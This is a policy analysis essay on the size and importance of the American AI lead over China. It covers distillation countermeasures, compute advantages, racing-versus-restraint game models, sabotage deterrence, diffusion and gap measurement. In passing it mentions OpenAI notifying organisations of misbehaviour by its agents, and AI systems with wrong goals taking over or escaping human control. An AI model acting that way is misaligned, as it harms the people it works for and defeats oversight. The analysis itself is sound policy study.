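American labs have also tried to make their released models harder to copy. Current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning is excellent training material. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of it, look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, and check any reasoning that users send back to their systems. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate for recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

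These figures measure how much reasoning leaks, not how much hiding it slows Chinese labs. Resellers in China offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skills, because users can see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and a laggard can test whether the code works. Chinese labs seem to have drawn most on the leaders' work in programming, according to ChinaTalk, and programming is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

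If the measures work, the lead should gradually grow toward 13 months. But if China no longer learns from American models, it would not slow down when American progress does. The United States therefore cannot count the same 6.5 months twice, once because China is further behind and again because China slows down with it. In the simple model above, blocking distillation leaves the possible delay at 13 months, but China would be further behind for most of that time, which would leave more room for error.

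### Compute as the real lead

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, thinks a lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. His figure covers each country as a whole, while IFP's ratio of 16 compares their top labs. He argues that as AI systems do more of the research, its speed depends increasingly on compute, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

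The gain in research speed is smaller than the difference in chips because some research steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so doubling the speed would take about four times the compute. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about two-sevenths of its compute and spend the rest on safety, security and customers. If it gave up half of its research compute, it would still be about a third faster than its counterpart.

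On these figures, the United States could slow down considerably without losing any of its lead. But an advantage of 1.9 to 1 should make the lead grow by almost six months a year, and the Chinese lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023. Either drafting has canceled out most of the difference in speed, or the difference will mostly appear later, as AI takes over more of the research. If it will appear later, Amodei's speed limit would restrict the automated research that turns extra chips into extra speed, so the United States might have to give up some of the advantage that was supposed to let it slow down without losing its lead.

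Parrack also argues that the United States could safely lose its research lead altogether. With models of equal quality, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every AI attacker that China deployed. If China used half of its compute for research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American labs each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much left. This assumes that numbers can make up for quality. The extra workers would be less reassuring if a slightly better model could find attacks that no number of weaker ones could stop, as people who expect a decisive strategic advantage might argue.

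Pacing might not slow a lab much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, Parrack writes, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. But a slower lab could have accidents too, and nobody has shown how many of these incidents a slower pace would have prevented.

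### How the lead could disappear

China could combine its compute in a single project while American labs continued to compete with one another. This would reduce the advantage of an American lab that has 3.5 times the compute of one Chinese lab. If four American labs shared their country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as the whole of China and, by Parrack's figures, would be about 1.5 times as fast. Hindustan Times reports that America's technology giants each have a larger number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. So pooling would leave less room for a slowdown, but probably some.

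Export controls could also fail, and they already leak. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had distilled from American models without permission. Chris McGuire, who recounted this at the Council on Foreign Relations, added that a joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, so the leak had not erased the American lead. Since then, the American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Together with measures against distillation, the tighter rules could increase the Chinese lag to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

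If the controls failed, each doubling of Chinese compute would shorten the lead that the United States gets from its chips by about three months, according to IFP's conversion. New data centers take time to build, so American officials would probably have some warning, but they would have to be willing to act on it. A slowdown that began with a seven-month lead may have to end early if the lead falls to four months.

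Theft could happen much faster. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or research secrets, and says that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. He considers this a reason to slow down, since the labs could use the time to improve their security. But Amodei's rule depends on having a lead, and a successful theft could eliminate it. Holding models back for longer would also make them more worth stealing, because the labs' internal models would be much better than anything China could get legally.

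The final danger comes from trying to make the lead as large as possible. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Short of that, they could pool their compute or put more money into chips, and so speed up just as the United States slowed down.

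Beijing's response to Amodei's essay gives some support to this worry. Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports, and the state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. That reading is unsurprising, since the essay recommends cutting China off from chips, chipmaking equipment and American models.

Amodei could reply that a large lead gives America leverage, and that China can't speed up much without enough chips, however alarmed it is. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomes, so hostility to his essay has not ruled out all cooperation. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any capability. His third step would require China to accept limits while America tried to keep it as far behind as possible, and Chinese leaders would want to know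 whether the limits would ever apply equally to both countries.

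## The case for restraint whatever the size of the gap

Sacks and Amodei disagree about how fast the United States should go, but both want it to stay ahead. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They say a country races if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first. Such a country avoids any rule that would slow its own labs and tries to slow its rivals.

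### Four versions of one game

Their argument relies only on self-interest. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign and revise them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one country | Racing view | Dangers added | Prize doubted | Cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
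| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. The second column lowers the value of a mutual race to account for five dangers. AI systems with the wrong goals could take over. A small group could misuse AI systems that obey it. A rival could start a war to stop the leader. Repeated disruptions could break down institutions. Finally, people could gradually hand power to AI systems until they no longer controlled much. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

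Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they reach each level of capability knowing less about how to control systems at that level. This is a good answer to the argument that racing helps safety researchers by giving them the most advanced systems sooner. More money for safety could make up for the lost time, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and compute away from safety. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails.

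But despite these dangers, racing is still better in the second column whatever the rival does. A lone racer could also lose control of its system, so it would be reasonable to lower the value of racing alone as well. The paper lowers it only in the third column, and for a different reason. There, it questions whether a slight lead brings a decisive strategic advantage. A country might need to be many levels of capability ahead, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got that far.

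Even then, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The case against racing depends on the last column, where cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable, for example through joint safety research and a lower risk of war, and so produces an assurance game. Taken literally, the numbers imply that a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same.

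The table does not include the size of the gap. The size could matter if a large lead made it more valuable to race alone, but on this account a lead of months is probably too small to be decisive.

### A trap for the winner

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack before anyone finished building it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

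- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- The leader hides its project. The size of the data centers makes this unlikely to work.
- The rival thinks it might win. This requires a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

The third possibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a large lead and then use it to slow down. A larger lead gives the leader more time for safety, but it also gives the rival less hope of winning and more reason to attack. Better security does not resolve this, because although it stops the rival from stealing the leader's models, which would make the lead worth little, it may leave force as the rival's only way to keep up.

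The leader could also lose control of what it builds, because the sudden jump in capability that would make superintelligence decisive would leave the least time to develop and test ways of controlling it. Finally, a system that could defeat foreign armies could also help the few people in charge of it seize power at home, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose that democracy even if it won the race.

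Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build if it does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. A further 10 percent chance that building starts a catastrophic war would also be roughly enough to reverse it.

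This argument doesn't work against people who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. If winning means market share, for example, as Sacks defines it, China has much less reason to bomb a data center. But the argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because his plan depends on superintelligence being decisive, and that same assumption makes the plan so dangerous.

### When self-interest favors stopping

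The model by Roussel and colleagues gives conditions under which two self-interested states would both hold back. It has five main quantities:

- **Δ** is the leader's advantage.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty. If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a higher σ makes a given advantage count for less.
- **B** is the boost from racing, which equals the risk of catastrophe a racer accepts divided by σ. With a 15 percent risk and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. Racing alone then multiplies a side's odds of winning by e^1.5, or about 4.5.
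- **W** is the winner's advantage, which is the same quantity as enmity (η).
- **C** is the cost of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C.

Each side holds back if C is high enough. When the rival is also holding back, the threshold is

C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1,

where the rival's chance is the one it has when both sides make the same choice. When the rival is racing, the threshold is

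C = (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1.

In both cases, the better the rival's chances, the worse a catastrophe has to be before a country prefers to stop. The table gives the thresholds for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader stops if laggard stops | Leader stops if laggard races | Laggard stops if leader stops | Laggard stops if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
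| 0 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C above 0.4 | C above 4.3 | C above 2.8 | C above 13.4 |
| 0.3 | always | always | C above 3.9 | C above 17.8 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to stop and the laggard less willing. In the earlier example, a leader 0.3 ahead held back while the laggard raced, which the paper calls subversion. If C is 5 instead of 2, two equal rivals still need to trust each other to stop, but rivals separated by a gap of 0.3 do not. The leader stops whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to stop too.

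The laggard will join a leader that has stopped if its C is above a threshold, which never exceeds about 4.2 however wide the gap becomes. If both sides put C higher than that, mutual restraint is stable at any gap. With W = 1, a C of 4.2 means that going from a safe loss to a catastrophe is 4.2 times as bad as going from a safe win to a safe loss. Someone who considers human extinction far worse than foreign domination would easily put C above 4.2, while someone who considers them equally bad has a C of zero and would race in most of these cases.

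The figure of 4.2 falls to about 2.6 if W is 0.7, and to 2.5 if σ is 0.2. It rises to 6.9 if racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one side always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. In the model, both sides also know the gap and choose only once. The model shows that restraint can serve a state's interests, but not that any government's values for C and W fall in the range where it does.

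### How a forecast can provoke an attack

A laggard that expects to lose can also attack the leader's project. Whether it is tempted to depends less on the current gap than on how it expects the gap to change.

Suppose a laggard believes that sabotage would stop the leader but carry a 30 percent chance of a ruinous war, and it considers domination by the leader just as bad as that war. If it expects to stay six months behind, it might put its chance of being dominated at 10 percent and do nothing. If it expects to fall two years behind, it might put that chance at 50 percent and prefer sabotage. The measured gap is the same in both cases, so a forecast can change the laggard's choice even if it is wrong.

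Such a country fears that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten its survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling." That advantage might be very hard to achieve, but foreign governments could fear it anyway.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a strike on a nuclear power's data centers could end in nuclear war. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war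 in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent an unfavorable shift in power. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what raises or lowers this risk. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This is awkward for advocates of restraint, who need leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to give up the race. A leader who takes it seriously but does not expect the rival to stop has more reason to attack.

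### Turning sabotage into deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to consider sabotage and want to make the threat of it a source of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each side knows its rival would disable any AI project that threatened the rival's survival. The methods would range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. If the threat is believable, neither side starts such a project.

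In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give fully autonomous AI research as the clearest example of what to deter. They want governments to discuss their red lines, escalate in steps and let each other verify what their data centers are doing. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until something more stable replaces it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country has little reason to give in to a threat of sabotage, since it loses its project whether it gives in or refuses and is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant country would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less alarming methods and would reveal its intentions. This defends sabotage better as an obstacle than as a deterrent, because some countries will refuse if refusing leaves them only slightly worse off than giving in.

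David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. A more immediate difficulty may be telling when a lab has moved from assisted to autonomous AI research. AI systems already speed up the research, but people still take part in it, and the change may happen gradually.

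MAIM also conflicts with protecting a lead. It works only while each side's projects remain visible and vulnerable, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei want American labs locked down against theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if labs became very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to deter attacks on its AI industry by committing to specific responses, such as sanctions. Those responses would punish the sabotage MAIM relies on.

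Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience does not require an estimate of the gap, but it would not stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

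### If the rival races anyway

The most common objection to restraint is that China would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that this is certain, and take no position on what to do if it were. They argue that a country's behavior affects its rival's choice. Racing suggests to the rival that it must race to protect itself and that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can also offer cooperation or threaten sabotage.

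In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was racing to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its chip export restrictions. There is some evidence that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues cite critics of a moratorium who point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national program, but a government that wanted such a program could build on it.

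American restraint could plausibly make China less likely to race, though this claim rests on reasoning about incentives rather than any observed case. Restraint would also leave Chinese labs with less American work to copy, which may matter more because it could slow them whether or not Beijing wanted to slow down.

How much the objection matters also depends on the gap. In the table of thresholds above, holding back alone at parity requires a C of almost nine, while a leader 0.3 ahead should always hold back. Mutual restraint can therefore make sense at any gap, but holding back alone is much easier to justify with a long lead.

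### Checking compliance

An agreement also has to survive suspicion of cheating. Katzke and Futerman's argument for accepting imperfect verification holds only if both governments fear the race itself, and Trump's lack of worry about extinction suggests one of them may not. A leader who believes superintelligence is decisive but not dangerous is in a prisoner's dilemma and gains from cheating, so the other side would need much better inspections.

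Inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would yet be using its product. But the companies most likely to attempt it also sell AI to the public, and a satellite image of a data center can't show whether its chips are serving customers or developing the next model.

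Better algorithms will make AI development easier to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centers to remain necessary for a while but not forever, and Rendall and colleagues think developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips and watching data centers could probably delay superintelligence by years, which would be valuable if researchers used the time well, but it could not prevent it indefinitely.

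Some restraint needs no verification. Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Sharing it might narrow the leading country's advantage, but someone who fears the race more than second place should be willing to accept that.

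## The case that the size of the lead is a poor guide

A country with the second-best AI models could gain more from AI than the country with the best if more of its companies use them. Suppose American models raise the output of a company that uses them by 10 percent, and Chinese models by 8 percent. If 30 percent of American companies and 50 percent of Chinese companies use AI, and all companies are the same size, AI adds 3 percent to American output and 4 percent to Chinese output. Improving American models so that they raise a company's output by 11 percent would bring the American figure to only 3.3 percent, while raising adoption to 45 percent would bring it to 4.5 percent.

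### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding (2023), a political scientist, argued to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that a country's ability to spread breakthroughs through its economy (diffusion capacity) is often a better guide to its long-run growth than its ability to make them first (innovation capacity). His reasons were that a breakthrough does little for productivity until businesses adopt it, and that businesses can adopt breakthroughs from abroad. People who looked only at innovation overestimated the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and he thought people were making the same mistake about China.

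Ding split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He concluded that the American lead should last and that regulating AI in the United States would not let China race ahead.

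His figures are old, and none measures the use of current AI models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming at broad use of AI, not at AGI. Their "AI Plus" initiative is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but Chan thinks Chinese industry as a whole is more concerned with efficiency, adoption and robotics. If only compute and AGI mattered, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

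Ding and Chan agree about what to watch, but Ding found China weak at spreading technology, while Chan describes a country working hard at it and having some success. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, used the top American and Chinese labs' systems about equally in May 2026. A month later, use of the American models had risen by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones had tripled. These figures show that developers around the world are choosing cheap Chinese models, but not that Chinese companies are becoming more productive.

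The US and China can also both lead at once, in different tasks, which a single figure in months doesn't show. Webster (2026), in *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, suggests thinking of AI capability as the set of tasks that particular users can get done. Some tasks are possible only with the best American models. Others require a good model that users can run on their own computers without the developer's permission, and for those a Chinese open-weight model may be the better choice.

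Chan still wants the United States to keep its edge at the frontier and to continue restricting chip exports, but he thinks most of its effort should go elsewhere.

### How long armed forces take

Ding warned the senators that his argument about growth had less bearing on military power. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes a separate argument about armed forces, using the history of electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris in 1870, but by 1914 only around half of the British battle fleet had electrically coordinated gunfire. Most of the benefit came from many small uses in communications, lighting, transport and weapons that accumulated over decades.

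Being the first to put electricity to a particular military use brought little advantage. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to support military electrification on the British scale. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian AI industry. They disagree with Michael Horowitz, who has suggested that commercial AI could spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. On either view, a lead of a few months in AI models would make little difference.

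The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the current American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former defense official, told the publication that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that soldiers trust. Soldiers need clean data, secure equipment, clear authority to act and connections to older systems. OpenAI's models, for example, are available to the Pentagon only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection. AI could still spread faster than electricity did, because software can run on computers that an army already has.

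A military can also lose access to its own country's best models. Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

A lead can survive slow absorption. If both countries take five years to field a new model, a six-month lead in the laboratory becomes a six-month lead in the field five years later. But if the United States takes five years and China takes four, China fields an equivalent system six months before the United States does. A one-year difference in absorption time is enough to reverse the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measures. Similarly, slowing American research by six months would delay the Pentagon by six months at most, and perhaps not at all if it is still absorbing the models it already has.

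The argument is weakest for cyberattacks, which don't require a new aircraft or thousands of retrained soldiers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned senators that AGI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon," such as an exceptional hacking capability. Bauschard also accepts that China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. That advantage would depend on whether defenders could keep up with that particular capability, which a general ranking of models doesn't measure.

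### How far ahead is far enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian met several people who, like Amodei, wanted a larger American lead. They said it would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how large it had to be.

Qian thinks this is because people judge the race by much more than the gap between models. They lump in China's advantages in talent, electricity and data, and its success in selling AI, releasing open-weight models and spreading them through the economy. Any of these can support a claim that China is catching up, even when its models are as far behind as before.

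Qian considers several of these advantages exaggerated:

- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and offer less compute for experiments.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
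- **Data.** Labs in both countries train on much the same public internet, and raw data matters less than it did. The first stage of training, which uses most of it, accounted for 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, projected that it would fall to 7 percent by late 2026.

The point about electricity is a good answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States during a short slowdown, but it is less reassuring over a decade. According to Chan, Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, while the American company Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. If Chinese factories eventually produce enough good chips, cheap electricity will become a bigger advantage.

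Qian's argument is also in tension with the writers who emphasize diffusion. Qian argues that many of the bundled factors are not critical to progress at the frontier, which is a good reason to leave them out when asking whether China will build the best model. But if economic and military power come mainly from using AI widely, Chinese adoption is part of the race and may be the most important part.

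Qian's other claim, that perceived threats determine how large a lead people want, does not depend on who is right about diffusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. They could agree with other participants about the size of the gap and still disagree about what to do. A lead can guide policy only if officials say beforehand what size would change their minds, as Aschenbrenner did when he contrasted two months with two years.

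### If AI automates AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of months decisive even if businesses and armies adopted AI slowly. The first lab to reach it might pull so far ahead that its rivals' better adoption of older models would hardly matter. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months relies on this argument, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to Amodei the view that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

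So far, rivals have matched each advance within months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes this as evidence that bursts of speed do not create lasting advantages. But a rival that matches the leader's earlier model is still behind, because the leader has moved on by then. The pattern also may not hold once AI does most of the research.

The outcome depends heavily on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once research is automated, more efficient software also means more research effort. Each doubling in efficiency then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

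Suppose two labs have equal, fixed amounts of compute. The leader automates its research, and its software becomes twice as efficient in the first six months. The laggard then starts from where the leader began and follows the same path without copying anything. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is.

| Months since the leader automated its research | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
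|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 11.7 |

The laggard is six months behind in every cell. When *r* is 0.5, that lag soon hardly matters, but when *r* is 2, its effect becomes enormous. The growth in the last column could not continue for long, because the formula reaches infinity after about 20 months and real progress would meet some limit first. So even if automated research makes a lead decisive, the length of the lead in months is a poor guide to its importance unless one also knows *r*.

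*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews estimates that suggest diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though these rest on limited data and simplified models. Limited compute might prevent one, because researchers have to test their ideas. If the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not sustain the acceleration, but nobody knows whether it does. The paper concludes that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

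### Would the lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models how the gaps between two economies in AI technology, deployment and hardware change after a head start of 3 to 24 months. A technology lead can fade as knowledge spreads, or grow because better AI speeds up research. Deployment can also extend the lead by generating experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware.

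Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start left the leader with at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 46 percent of runs. A 24-month head start did so in 62 percent. But with either head start, the two economies tended back toward parity in about one-fifth of runs. A longer head start made dominance more extreme without making a lasting lead much more likely.

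The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the yearly rate at which a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that a lead grows by itself. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labor completely and that nobody loses control of it. Even so, dominance usually took a long time. Sytsma's plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about ten years when the technology lead reinforced itself, although a few runs took only three.

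In the small remainder of cases, 82 runs, the leader reached a 100-fold gap without any self-reinforcing lead in technology, almost always by investing its extra income in hardware. These runs complicate the idea that diffusion would stop mattering, because they suggest a country could fall far behind economically even if it could copy every new model.

Whoever holds a large lead in software still has to turn it into power over other countries. AI systems might design and run robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This would avoid much of the slow work of adapting existing armed forces. But it would also make the contest depend more on manufacturing, and Chan thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match the scale of Chinese production.

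The leader would also have to secure its models against theft. On the five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes, so a lab that waited until its research was accelerating to improve its security would probably be too late.

### What each side needs to be true

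A lead of months is decisive only if *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research and a shortage of compute for experiments does not stop the acceleration. The leader must then prevent theft and turn its better software into an advantage that a nuclear-armed rival cannot resist, before that rival catches up or attacks. These conditions are demanding, and a rapid intelligence explosion would by itself satisfy only the first two.

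If any of these conditions fails, a lead of months is probably not decisive, though it could still be dangerous in a field such as hacking. Adoption is the better guide only if progress is also gradual enough that widespread use of a slightly older model is worth more than limited use of the newest one. That seems true for most businesses and armies today, but it is much less certain for a lab that can immediately use its newest model to develop the next one.

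The two views support different kinds of slowdown. If adoption matters most, Parrack's proposal to slow research while deployment continues would do little harm to the United States, but holding back every release for safety tests would delay the uses that bring most of the benefits. If automated research could make a lead decisive, the lead measured today matters less than how much of it remains when that automation begins and how much compute each side can then give its automated researchers.

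## How the gap is measured and what the measurements show

On October 5, 2026, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3 percent, a record low, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the best Chinese model 12 points behind on a 100-point scale, about a fifth below the leader's score. The two firms used different tests, and much of the disagreement about the American lead comes from choices like this about how to measure it.

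### Lags in months

A lag in months is the time between the leader reaching a score and the laggard reaching it. But two models rarely get the same score, and labs release new models only every few weeks or months, so analysts need a rule for the time between releases.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate the lag for each day, it takes that day's best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops. This is partly why it has ranged from four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. When Epoch's data ended in December 2025, no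 Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, a score of 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. The low end would put it below o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and the high end would put it above GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three months after Qwen3-Max. Most leading Chinese models have narrower ranges, and the average lag over three years is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

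The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a similar method that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions (CAISI, 2026). The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and CAISI estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. In its May 2026 report, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

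These lags are all backward-looking. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 used Epoch's index to estimate both a backward-looking and a forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap was about five months. But if Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate, they would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. This forward-looking figure is much less certain, because it extrapolates a trend and relies on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

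### Head-to-head ratings

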